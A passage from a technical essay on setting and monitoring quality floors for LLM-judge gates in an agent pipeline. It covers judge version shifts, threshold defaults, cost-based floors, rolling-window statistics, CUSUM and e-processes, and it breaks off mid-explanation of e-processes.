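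A gap of this size is not unusual. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the judges' average scores had a spread of 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A floor therefore needs a named judge and prompt. In practice, a floor of 0.75 scored by GPT-4o may be closer to a floor of 0.58 scored by Opus than to one of 0.75 scored by Opus.

### What changes when a judge is updated

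Even if a team keeps the same judge and prompt, its scores can shift when the provider releases a new version of the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in every pair. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient (out of 1,000) from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6. On a 0 to 1 scale, a 133-point drop would lower a rolling mean of 0.78 to about 0.65. Opus shifted by only 19 points from 4.5 to 4.6.

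Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) argue in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a single accuracy figure cannot describe a change of judge. They audited eight judges for properties including accuracy, resistance to bias and whether different judges make the same errors.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, go further and ask what kind of change has happened, because the remedy depends on it. They describe a judge with a simple model:

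s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

The judge gives an output x the score s(x). It forms several underlying assessments, z(x), such as the output's soundness, evidence and novelty. It weights these by w, sums them and adds an offset b. The function g converts the total to a number on the scale, with higher totals giving higher scores. A new version of the judge can change any of these parts.

If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves. Every output's score shifts in the same direction, and the order of the outputs stays the same. Calibration corrects this by converting between the old and new scales.

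If w changes, the *order* of outputs changes. A judge that gives more weight to evidence and less to novelty will rank some outputs above others that used to score higher. No formula can convert the old scores to new ones, because two outputs with the same old score may now get different new ones. The fix is either to rescore the outputs with the new judge or to keep the old judge.

If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution* and gives almost everything the same score. Converting the scores can't recover the lost differences, so the remedy is to withhold the new judge.

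Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models on a pool of machine learning research proposals, some with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. They fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before seeing the scores. The table gives the shift in the average score and the gap between the scores of clean and flawed proposals, both in standard deviations. The last column shows the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

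| Update | Shift in average | Clean–flawed gap | Tied pairs | Change in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% | 59% |

Qwen became more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. The researchers class this shift as mainly a change of origin.

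Gemma's average score barely moved, and the shift could be due to chance, but the order of its scores changed a lot. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. It was also much better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones, so a judge can improve and still invalidate every threshold that a team set with the old version.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. When asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. Apparently it could still tell them apart but could no longer express the difference as a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the collapse did not occur when the same model reviewed code.

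The turnover figures include ordinary noise. When the researchers ran the same version twice, a good part of the top 30% also changed. The update itself added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's 59% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old version was already erratic and 86% of pairs were tied, so the selection depends heavily on how a program breaks ties. The 93% on one value is much better evidence that the judge had failed.

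The researchers tested whether missing background knowledge explained the gap between the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma. They gave both versions of each model identical packets of facts about each proposal. This closed very little of the gap, and packets of irrelevant facts closed about as much. These results suggest that missing knowledge was not the explanation, although packets written by experts might have closed more of the gap.

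### What each failure does to a fixed floor

The due diligence pipeline has a rolling mean of 0.78. If a new judge scores every report 0.06 lower, the mean settles at 0.72 and the gate reverts, even though the reports are as good as before. In live data, this looks the same as a real decline. If the new judge scores 0.06 higher, a pipeline that used to average 0.70 now passes at 0.76. A team that has scored some saved reports with both judges can correct for the shift by moving the floor to 0.69 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

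A new judge can rank reports differently without changing their mean score. Suppose the old judge scores four reports 0.82, 0.78, 0.72 and 0.68, and the new one scores them 0.70, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72. Both sets average 0.75, but the first and second reports are above the floor under the old judge, and the second and third are above it under the new one. A gate that checks only the mean would give the same result, while one that blocks individual reports would deliver a different selection. Agent Capsules could also choose a different compound tier if the new judge gives more weight to what that tier does well. The team would have to rescore saved reports from each tier and then reset the floor, because moving the floor alone would not correct the change in ranking.

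When the judge's scores lose resolution, the gate stops responding to quality. If the judge gives nearly everything 0.80, the gate passes nearly everything, and if it gives nearly everything 0.70, the gate blocks nearly everything. The scores would also have a very low standard deviation, which on a dashboard looks like an unusually stable pipeline.

Zhang and Yang compared two OpenAI models as judges on 220 proposals and found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. With a fixed acceptance threshold of 6 points, the models disagreed on whether to accept 32.7% of the proposals. Calibration reduced this to 19.1%.

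### Auditing a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a team switches versions. It needs a fixed set of examples, called anchors, which should include outputs known to be good, outputs with known flaws and ordinary ones. Both versions score the anchors, preferably several times, and the team then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? The warning signs are that more than half of the scores fall on one value, or that the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations. If so, the team should not deploy it.
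2. Has the order changed by more than noise? The test compares how well the rankings from the two versions agree with how well each version agrees with itself on a second run. If the agreement between versions is lower than both, the team should rescore or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the threshold? If so, the team should calibrate.

Two hundred calls at $0.014 each would cost about $3, so price is not much of an obstacle for short outputs. About 24 anchors were enough to classify a healthy judge, as long as they included both good and flawed examples.

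The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing most of the data from the three open-weight updates, but then applied them unchanged to the GPT pair and to two DeepSeek models. In both cases, they concluded that the new judge was healthy and needed calibration.

That conclusion fits poorly with their second question. The two GPT versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, and so did the two Qwen versions. On a literal reading of the audit, the team should have rescored in both cases, not just calibrated. After calibration, 19.1% of decisions still differed, which also suggests that some of the rankings had changed. A team that uses this audit would do well to treat calibration as a partial fix unless the rankings clearly match.

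The choice of anchors matters too. The GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions about the anchors but on 32.7% in the larger pool, so the audit detected the disagreement but greatly underestimated it. For Qwen, a conversion formula fitted to 24 anchors left the average slightly further off than no correction. Formulas fitted to 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed about three quarters of the shift. For the due diligence pipeline, the best anchors for calibration would be a random sample of its own past reports, with a few deliberately damaged ones added to test resolution.

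A team should also save the old judge's scores while that judge is still available, or it may have nothing to compare the new judge with. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, one of the twelve models became unavailable when its provider restricted access to it as a legacy version.

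## Choosing the floor

A floor of 0.75 is stricter with some judges than with others, so a team should choose the judge and its prompt before choosing the number. The number can come from convention, a percentile of past scores, a curve of cost against quality, the harm that errors cause, or a failure rate that the team will tolerate. Only the last two base the floor on the consequences of a wrong report, but they also need the most work, because people have to check some of the outputs.

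### Default thresholds

Many teams probably start with their tool's default threshold. DeepEval's *G-Eval* documents a judge metric that runs more than 10 million times a day. By default, the metric passes any score of at least 0.5, and the documentation gives no reason for that value. Its sample scoring guide labels everything from 3 to 6 out of 10 "Mostly correct", so the default would fail some mostly correct answers and pass others. Developers can also turn the threshold off and only record scores, which seems sensible until they have a basis for choosing a floor.

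LiteLLM sets its default at 80 out of 100 and blocks anything lower unless the developer changes the setting. It gives no reason either.

OpenAI's *Graders* includes a field for a pass threshold but states no default, and OpenAI's Ruby library leaves the field empty. The main example in *Graders* sets the threshold to 0.5, the same score its prompt assigns to answers "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference. If a score equal to the threshold counts as a pass, those answers pass. OpenAI is now deprecating graders.

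Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) does give brief reasons for its default thresholds. ADK's *Why evaluate agents* sets 1.0 for tool calls, to require a complete match with the expected calls, and 0.8 for the response, to allow "a small margin of error". Neither default applies to a judge, since the response score only counts words shared with a reference answer. The reason given for 0.8 would fit 0.7 or 0.9 equally well. Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* sets the same two thresholds to 0.8 and 0.5.

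For criteria that do use a judge, the examples in ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* mostly set the threshold at 0.8, with one at 0.7 and one at 1.0. The judge's scores are shares of yes-or-no verdicts, so they can take only a few values. The example with a threshold of 0.7 has two questions about a whole conversation, so the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as 1.0.

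Google Cloud's default minimum score for similarity in meaning is 3 on a scale of 0 to 4. That converts to 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1, though any match with other floors of 0.75 is presumably a coincidence.

These defaults are useful for getting a gate running, but DeepEval, LiteLLM and ADK come with no data showing that outputs above them are good enough. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes its suggested thresholds as starting points that teams should adjust for risk, traffic and the failures they see in production. It seems right to treat the three tools' defaults the same way.

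### Where 0.75 came from

Ray calibrated the Agent Capsules floor on the due diligence task and calls it a design parameter, not a universal standard. Code generation or customer support would need a different floor. Ray does not describe the calibration, including who decided which reports were acceptable or what other values the test covered.

Ray describes 0.75 as a conservative default that requires compound output to be at least as good as fine mode's. A fixed floor cannot guarantee this because the rule doesn't use fine mode's score.

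Ray also suggests 0.85 for premium customers and 0.65 for customers who care more about cost. The same two values appear in an example with different floors for different groups, where the final synthesis must reach 0.85 and information gathering only 0.65. Ray reports no test of either value, but the 21 scores for different models, modes and groups on the due diligence pipeline give an idea of their effect:

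| Floor | Scores that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 18 of 21 |
| 0.75 | 10 of 21 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 21 |

Most of the scores lie in a narrow band, so moving the floor by 0.10 changes the result for around half of them. The choice of judge matters nearly as much as the choice between the premium and low-cost floors, which are 0.20 apart, because GPT-4o scores about 0.17 higher than Opus. A premium customer whose reports are judged by GPT-4o might get little more protection than a low-cost customer whose reports are judged by Opus.

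### A percentile of past scores

Agent Capsules includes a tool, calibrate(), that recommends settings for a new kind of task. It runs the same representative tasks in fine and compound modes and records quality, latency and tokens for each group. It then recommends a floor at the 5th percentile of observed quality, the score that 5% of runs fall below. The developer reviews the recommendation before applying it.

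Suppose a pipeline's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A floor set at the 5th percentile would be 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.70. A much worse pipeline with a mean of 0.60 and the same spread would get a floor of about 0.50. Each floor can help detect a decline from that pipeline's usual level, but neither shows that the usual level is good enough.

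Ray does not specify whether the percentile comes from fine runs, compound runs or both. If it comes from compound runs, about 95% of them will pass by construction, however poor they are. A floor based on fine runs at least reflects the quality of the mode that the team already accepts.

A 5th percentile is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 20 runs, the estimate depends on the lowest one or two scores, so one unusual report can change it a lot. There is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that none of the 20 runs scores below the true 5th percentile, and then the recommended floor will probably be too high. The percentile also describes single runs, while the gate compares it with an average, which varies much less.

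### A curve of cost against quality

Ray recommends choosing the floor from a measured tradeoff. The team runs the pipeline under many settings and records the cost and quality of each, which shows how much it must pay for a given score. Ray's comparison with DSPy, whose MIPROv2 optimizer adds worked examples to the prompts, is a small example. It ran a five-agent due diligence pipeline on seven tasks, with Sonnet doing the work and Opus judging.

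| Configuration | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Capsules, fine | 21,455 | 13,297 | 34,753 | 0.633 |
| Agent Capsules, automatic with evaluator | 27,910 | 15,594 | 43,505 | 0.680 |
| Agent Capsules, sequential | 16,443 | 24,268 | 40,711 | 0.761 |
| DSPy, uncompiled | 34,851 | 15,650 | 50,501 | 0.749 |
| DSPy with MIPROv2 | 102,612 | 26,121 | 128,733 | 0.709 |

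Only fine mode and sequential mode are worth considering on total tokens, because the other three use more tokens than sequential and score lower. Any floor above 0.633 and up to 0.761 would select sequential, so 0.75 gives the same result as any other floor in that range. A floor of 0.77 would rule out all five modes.

Total tokens can be misleading, though, because providers usually charge more for output than for input. If output tokens cost five times as much, sequential mode costs 57% more than fine mode, not 17%. At that ratio, uncompiled DSPy is 18% cheaper than sequential mode and scores only 0.012 lower, well below the 0.030 that Ray treats as the smallest difference Opus can detect. Ray's headline saving of 19% over uncompiled DSPy becomes an extra cost once output tokens cost more than about 2.1 times as much as input tokens. Caching discounts would change the figures again, so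 a team should draw this curve in money, using its own provider's prices.

The quality measure needs the same scrutiny. Ray's sweep of settings also measures schema compliance, the share of required fields that an output contains, but a report can contain every required field and still have poor analysis.

Ray presents schema compliance as an independent check on the judge, but four of the compliance figures equal the judge scores for the same model and group to three decimal places: 0.725 for GPT-4o-mini's research, 0.583 for GPT-4o's research, 0.608 for Haiku's analysis and 0.675 for Sonnet's analysis. Coincidence seems very unlikely. If figures for one measure ended up in the table for the other, some of the apparent judge scores may reflect structure rather than quality, which would make them a poor basis for choosing a floor.

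To choose a point on the curve, a team has to know how much a bad report costs. Even a perfect curve shows only how much it costs to reach each level of quality.

### The cost of errors

Suppose that using the cheaper output saves an amount B and that a bad output costs L more than the fallback's output would have. Let p be the probability that the cheaper output is acceptable. The saving is certain and the loss occurs with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is

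B − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if

p > 1 − B/L

If a cheaper report saves $0.02 and a bad report costs $1, the cheaper one is worth using only when it has more than a 98% chance of being acceptable. If a bad report costs $100, the threshold rises to 99.98%. A 75% threshold would be right only if a bad report cost $0.08, four times the saving, and few buyers of due diligence would put the cost of a misleading report that low.

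A $0.014 judge call on every compound run would also cut the mode's net saving from $0.02 to $0.006 and raise the required chance from 98% to 99.4%. Judging only a sample of runs would cost less but catch fewer bad reports.

The rule assumes that the fallback produces an acceptable report. If it does so only with probability q, the cheaper mode needs

p > q − B/L

where L is now the cost of a bad report compared with an acceptable one. With q = 0.90 and the original figures of $0.02 and $1, the cheaper report needs more than an 88% chance of being acceptable. A weak fallback therefore justifies a lower bar, because refusing the cheaper report does not guarantee a good one.

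These bars are probabilities. Judge scores aren't, so to apply the rule, a team needs to map each score to the share of reports with that score that people accept. The invented figures below show such a map for two judges.

| Judge score | Accepted by people, judge A | Accepted by people, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.79 | 82% | 95% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 99% | 99.5% |

For a required chance of 98%, the floor on single reports should be about 0.90 with judge A and about 0.80 with judge B. A team couldn't tell from the raw score alone that a floor of 0.75 is too low for judge A. At that floor, it would deliver reports in the lowest band, where each one saves $0.02 but causes an expected loss of $0.18.

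### A tolerated failure rate

L can be hard to estimate, especially when the harm is to a company's reputation or to someone outside the company. A team may find it easier to set a limit on unacceptable reports, such as no more than 2 in 100.

A floor translates most directly into a tolerated failure rate when the score is the share of outputs that pass. Langfuse's *How to build an LLM evaluation strategy* shows a release gate that runs an application on a test set, counts exact matches with the expected answers and blocks the release if fewer than 95% match. This gate tolerates a 5% failure rate on that test set. ADK's judge for matching a reference answer scores the share of responses it considers valid, so a threshold of 0.8 tolerates one invalid response in five, by the judge's count.

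Small test sets make such a limit less strict than it looks. Langfuse advises using tens to low hundreds of items for frequent checks. With 50 items, a 95% threshold allows two failures. An application that is right 90% of the time would still pass about 11% of test runs, while one that is right exactly 95% of the time would fail almost half of them.

A team that uses an overall judge score has to compare the scores with human labels before it can set a floor that matches the failure rate it will tolerate.

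A tolerated failure rate can also let through individual reports that the cost rule would reject. Suppose 90% of reports have a 0.5% chance of being bad and the other 10% have a 10% chance. The overall failure rate is 1.45%, which is within a 2% limit. But with the saving of $0.02 and the loss of $1, accepting a report from the riskier group loses money on average, so the team would do better to send those reports to the fallback.

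### A fixed floor or a comparison with the fallback

When Agent Capsules rejects compound mode, it runs the work in fine mode. In the DSPy comparison, fine mode scored 0.633, below the floor of 0.75. A compound mode that scored 0.72 would fail the gate, and the system would replace it with fine mode, whose score was 0.087 lower.

Automatic mode with the evaluator on, the setup that uses the gate, averaged 0.680. Running everything in sequential mode scored 0.761 and used fewer tokens. This seems to conflict with Ray's claim that the controller matches an oracle that always picks the higher-scoring mode. But Ray makes that claim only for a full rolling window, which is ten runs by default, and the test had seven tasks, so the gate may not have had time to settle. Seven tasks are also too few for firm conclusions, and Ray doesn't report how much the scores varied.

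A fixed floor can also fail in the other direction. Suppose fine mode scores 0.90 and compound mode scores 0.78, which is above the floor. The gate allows the switch, and customers get output that scores 0.12 lower, even though no one decided that the saving was worth the drop in quality.

The alternative to a fixed floor is a relative gate, which compares compound mode with fine mode and allows only a limited loss. Ray's introduction describes the Agent Capsules gate as a check of compound output against the fine-mode baseline, but the controller's rule uses only the fixed floor. The table compares a floor of 0.75 with a relative gate that tolerates a loss of 0.05. The LangGraph row comes from Ray's test of Agent Capsules on the 14-agent pipeline.

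| Case | Fine mode | Compound mode | Floor of 0.75 | Relative gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy comparison, sequential | 0.633 | 0.761 | Allow | Allow |
| Invented, weak fallback | 0.633 | 0.72 | Refuse | Allow |
| LangGraph comparison | 0.827 | 0.815 | Allow | Allow |
| Invented, strong fallback | 0.90 | 0.78 | Allow | Refuse |

A relative gate is also more robust to a judge update that shifts every score equally, because the difference between the modes does not change. It loses this advantage if the new judge ranks the reports differently.

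Commey recommends comparing every changed prompt with the previous version before release. Even changes that look harmless can lower quality. In one of Commey's tests, adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut the number of cases Qwen 2.5 passed on document-based question answering from 26 of 30 to 9. Fixed checks, not a judge, measured that drop, and a fixed floor would also catch a drop that large. The comparison is more useful for smaller losses that leave the score above the floor.

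### Testing both modes on the same tasks

Comparing two averages is not enough, because a small difference may be noise. A paired non-inferiority test deals with this. The team runs both modes on the same n tasks and has the same judge score both outputs. For each task it computes the difference d, compound minus fine. It also chooses a margin δ in advance, the largest average loss that it will accept. Compound mode passes if

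mean(d) − t × s/√n > −δ

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t comes from Student's t distribution (about 1.73 for 20 tasks at 95% confidence). The left side is a cautious estimate of the average difference, and the test passes if that estimate stays within the margin. Pairing helps because a hard-to-research company tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

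Suppose compound mode averages 0.01 below fine mode, s is 0.06 and δ is 0.05. With 20 tasks, the left side is −0.033 and compound mode passes. With seven tasks, as in the DSPy comparison, the same average difference gives −0.054 and compound mode fails.

An ordinary test for a difference would protect quality less well, because a small, noisy sample tends to show no significant difference between the modes and make the switch look safe. In a non-inferiority test, weak data make the switch harder to justify.

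The margin still needs a justification. If people label each report as acceptable or not, the cost rule provides one. It allows compound mode's share of acceptable reports to be at most B/L below fine mode's, which is 2 percentage points with the figures above. If the two modes are equally good but get different verdicts on 10% of tasks, a team needs about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 labeled reports, for an 80% chance of passing with a margin this small. Judge scores cost much less to collect, but a margin such as 0.05 on those scores has no direct connection to cost.

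The test also requires fine-mode runs, which reduce the saving. A team could run one large comparison before the switch and then repeat it on a small random share of live tasks. For a pipeline that runs a thousand times a day, rerunning 2% of tasks in fine mode would give 20 pairs a day.

### Combining the two gates

A fixed floor still has advantages. It takes one line to state, needs no fine-mode runs and lets an auditor check each decision from the log. Langfuse recommends documenting a measurement method and a threshold for every aspect of quality, partly so that a team can show regulators what it checked. It also points out that a gate based on ordinary code is easier to defend because it gives the same result every time. A fixed floor on judge scores has only part of that benefit, because the scores can vary.

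The strongest argument for a fixed floor is that it stays the same when pipeline scores fall. Suppose each new version of a pipeline may score up to 0.03 less than the previous one. Starting from 0.90, six versions in a row could pass while the score fell to 0.72. A floor of 0.75 would stop the sixth. A live comparison with fine mode has a similar weakness. If a broken search tool lowers fine mode's score from 0.90 to 0.60, a compound mode that scores 0.58 can still pass.

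Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, offer a rule that combines both kinds of gate:

threshold = max(domain floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)

The rule was designed for the EU AI Act, which requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no numbers. The software applies it to the share of adversarial tests that an AI system passes. The domain floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, so a later decline in the system does not lower the threshold. The software records all three inputs with their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

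Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the inputs currently rest on expert judgment, and they do not test whether the rule picks good thresholds. The rule's main benefit is that people can see and challenge the choices, such as a recorded floor of 0.75 with a weak justification.

The rule is easy to apply to a compound pipeline if the team uses fine mode's documented score as the baseline. With a domain floor of 0.75 and a tolerated loss of 0.05, a fine-mode score of 0.90 gives a threshold of 0.85, so compound mode fails with a score of 0.78. In the LangGraph comparison, the threshold is 0.777 and compound mode passes with 0.815. The same judge has to produce both the baseline and the live scores, and after a judge update the team should rescore the baseline and recheck the domain floor.

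In the DSPy comparison, the baseline minus the tolerated loss is 0.583, so the domain floor of 0.75 applies. Sequential mode passes with 0.761, but a compound mode at 0.72 would fail and the work would go to fine mode, which scores only 0.633. The combined rule can therefore still replace a mode with a lower-scoring one. To prevent this, a team needs to apply the domain floor to the fallback as well and decide in advance what happens when both modes fail. For due diligence, sending the report to a person seems safest. If that is too slow or expensive, the system could keep whichever mode scores higher and alert the team.

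## Estimating quality over a rolling window

A rolling mean estimates the average score a pipeline would get over many runs. The gate compares this estimate with the floor as if it were exact, but chance variation in the scores can put the estimate on the wrong side of the floor.

### The standard error of the mean

If a window holds w independent scores with standard deviation s, the typical distance between their mean and the true average is the standard error:

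SE = s/√w

A window of ten therefore cuts the spread of single scores by a factor of about 3.2.

Ray justifies the window by the judge's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.032. A gate that acted on single scores would revert whenever the judge happened to give a low one. But scores usually vary more between pipeline runs than the judge's noise can explain. Many of the standard deviations Ray reports over seven runs lie between 0.05 and 0.14. For Sonnet's code reviews with escalation, the standard deviation was 0.068. If Opus's noise as the judge was 0.012 there, it accounted for only about 3% of the variance, and nearly all the rest came from the pipeline's output.

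This extra variation matters most near the floor. Suppose a pipeline's true average is 0.77 and its standard deviation is 0.068. The standard error for ten runs is 0.0215, so the floor of 0.75 is 0.93 standard errors below the average. If window means are normally distributed, about 18% of full windows will fall below the floor even though the pipeline meets it. If judge noise of 0.032 were the only variation, about 2% would.

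The 18% is uncertain because seven runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The 95% confidence interval around 0.068 runs from about 0.044 to 0.150, which would put the share of low windows between 7% and 34%.

A longer window gives fewer low readings but reacts more slowly. For a pipeline that runs a thousand times a day, the last two columns of the table show how long each window's estimate takes to fall below 0.75 after the scores drop from 0.85 to 0.65.

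| Window | Standard error | Low readings at a true average of 0.77 | Runs to react | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.030 | 26% | 3 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 0.022 | 18% | 6 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 0.012 | 5% | 16 | 23 minutes |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.2% | 51 | 73 minutes |

At that volume, a window of 30 or even 100 seems better than a window of ten. A pipeline that runs ten times a day would take more than five days to react with a window of 100, so it may need a shorter window, even though the estimate will be noisier.

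### How large a fall the gate can catch

After a sudden fall, old scores keep the mean up until enough new ones replace them. Ignoring noise, the mean drops below the floor after k bad runs, where k is the first whole number above

w × (old average − floor) / (old average − new average)

For a fall from 0.85 to 0.65 with a window of ten, this gives 10 × 0.10/0.20 = 5. After five bad runs the mean is exactly 0.75, which still passes, so the gate reverts on the sixth. A fall from 0.85 to 0.31, about the average in Ray's code-review test without escalation, triggers a revert after two runs. A fall to 0.74 triggers one after ten runs, and a fall to 0.76 never does, though customers lose almost as much quality as they do at 0.74.

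The gate is far less sensitive if the floor comes from Ray's calibrate() tool, which recommends the 5th percentile of single-run scores. For normally distributed scores, that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The standard error of a ten-score mean is the standard deviation divided by √10, so the floor is 1.645 × √10, or about 5.2, standard errors below the average.

In the earlier example, a pipeline with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06 got a floor of about 0.70. If its true average falls to 0.74, only about 2% of full windows will be below that floor. The average has to fall by about 0.10 before half of the windows are below it. A team that wants 5% of healthy windows to fall below the floor should set it at 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.06/√10, or about 0.77. The 0.70 floor suits a check on single scores, such as the shadow evaluation.

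### Partly filled and overlapping windows

Ray does not specify what the gate does before it has ten compound scores. If it averages the scores it has so far, the earliest averages are the least reliable. For the pipeline with a true average of 0.77, the first score alone has a 38% chance of falling below the floor, and a mean of three scores has a 31% chance. If the gate waits for a full window, ten reports go out unchecked. A reasonable compromise is to use a lower floor for the first few runs, so that only a very bad start triggers a revert.

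Once the window is full, successive means share nine of their ten scores and have a correlation of 0.9. This weakens the escalation rule, which waits for two consecutive low readings. At a true average of 0.77, two low readings in a row would occur about 3% of the time if the readings were independent. With the overlap, they occur about 13% of the time, because roughly three quarters of low readings are followed by another.

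A single bad report can also cause both readings. Nine scores of 0.80 and one of 0.20 average 0.74, which is low enough to trigger a revert, although Ray writes that several scores below the floor must accumulate first. If the next report scores 0.80 and replaces another 0.80, the mean stays at 0.74 and the group escalates. A median, or a rule that counts low scores in the window, would prevent this, though a team may want one disastrous report to trigger a response.

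### When the tasks change

The standard error formula assumes independent scores from a stable process. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed language models rarely meet these assumptions. Users adapt to earlier answers, search results change and providers update models, so successive outputs depend on one another.

The mean is less reliable than the formula suggests when scores are correlated. Suppose adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because customers order reports on similar companies together, and the correlation fades with distance (0.09 two runs apart, and so on). The standard error for ten runs then rises from 0.022 to 0.028, and the share of low readings at a true average of 0.77 rises from 18% to 24%.

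The mix of tasks can also change the true average. Suppose reports on listed companies average 0.85 and reports on private ones, which publish less, average 0.70. With 70% listed companies, the pipeline averages 0.805. If that share falls to 30%, the average drops to 0.745 and the gate will probably revert, although the pipeline handles each kind of company as well as before. Fine mode would probably score lower on private companies too. Running both modes on the same sample of tasks would show whether compound mode had become worse relative to fine mode.

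A new mix of tasks can make the judge less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between an unchanged judge and the intended human verdicts when the cases change. For example, a judge that agreed with experts on reports about listed companies might score fluent guesses too highly in reports about private companies. The rolling mean would then stay high while quality fell.

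### After a revert

Once a group returns to fine mode, it produces no new compound scores, so the rolling mean doesn't change, even if a faulty search tool is working again or the difficult tasks have passed.

Before Agent Capsules can try compound mode again, the balanced preset requires at least three new fine-mode observations, and 80% of the composition scores in the window must meet the threshold. These scores measure coordination and tool use, so whether compound quality has recovered remains unknown until the next shadow evaluation.

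A shadow evaluation that uses only one score is a weak test. A compound mode with a true average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.068 would pass about 23% of the time, and would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The system could then switch back and forth between modes, delivering a few poor reports each time.

Ray mentions resetting the composition scores but not the quality scores. If the old quality scores remain, the group re-enters compound mode with a mean just below the floor, and one ordinary score may not raise it enough. If the system clears them, the first readings will be noisy again. It would be better to keep running compound mode in shadow on a small share of tasks after a revert, and to return only after perhaps ten new scores have passed.

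### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A single full window has an 18% chance of falling below the floor, but the gate takes a reading after every compound run. A hundred runs contain ten windows that do not overlap, and the chance that at least one of them falls below the floor is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. The overlapping windows can only raise this chance, so a pipeline with a true average of 0.77 is very likely to revert within 100 runs.

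False reverts remain likely even with more headroom above the floor. At a true average of 0.80, only 1% of full windows average below the floor, but a thousand runs a day contain 100 non-overlapping windows, so the chance of a false revert on a given day is at least 63%.

A 5% error rate for one planned test doesn't hold for someone who tests after every observation and stops at the first positive result. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who keep collecting data until a result becomes significant, which Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

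A gate is also built to stop early, because its first low reading ends the compound-mode run. A team can still use such a rule, but it should calculate the chance of a false alarm over a day or a month.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method from quality control for detecting a change quickly. It adds up evidence of a decline and never lets the total go below zero. For scores with a normal distribution and a constant spread, a simple version is

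S = max(0, previous S + k − score)

For CUSUM, k is halfway between a good average and the bad average the team wants to catch. With averages of 0.85 and 0.65, k is 0.75. A score of 0.85 lowers the total by 0.10, though never below zero, and a score of 0.65 raises it by 0.10. If the alarm sounds at 0.30, CUSUM detects a fall to 0.65 in three runs, while the rolling mean takes six. CUSUM is faster here because earlier good scores cannot push its total below zero, whereas in a rolling mean they offset the first bad scores.

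The usual measure of false alarms for CUSUM is the average run length, the average number of runs before one occurs. For a true average of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.068, a standard approximation gives about 130 runs. The ten-run mean averages fewer than 57 runs before a false alarm. CUSUM does better on both counts in this example, but setting its threshold requires knowing how much healthy scores vary. If the standard deviation is actually 0.10 instead of 0.068, false alarms will be much more frequent.

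There is also a limit to how fast any method can be. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses a classical result for the average delay:

delay ≥ ln(γ)/D

γ is the required average run length, and D measures how much evidence one observation gives of the change. The bound holds approximately when γ is large. For normal scores, D is the squared size of the fall divided by twice the variance. With false alarms at least 1,000 runs apart, the limit is about 1.6 runs for a fall from 0.85 to 0.65 and about 40 runs for a fall from 0.77 to 0.73. A gate that promises to catch the smaller fall within ten runs must therefore accept frequent false alarms.

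Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin tested detectors for the point where a language model starts to make things up. With false alarms 100 tokens apart, the shortest possible delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, and every detector missed more than two thirds of cases. Most of the shortfall came from the score carrying too little information, which a better alarm rule can't fix.

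### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a team may check after every observation without losing control of false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. A bettor starts with wealth of 1 and bets against a claim, here that the true average is at least 0.75. After each run, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(0.75 − score))

The stake λ sets how much the bettor risks. The bettor's wealth rises when a score is below 0.75 and falls when it is above. λ can be at most 4, since a higher stake would make the wealth negative after a score of 1.

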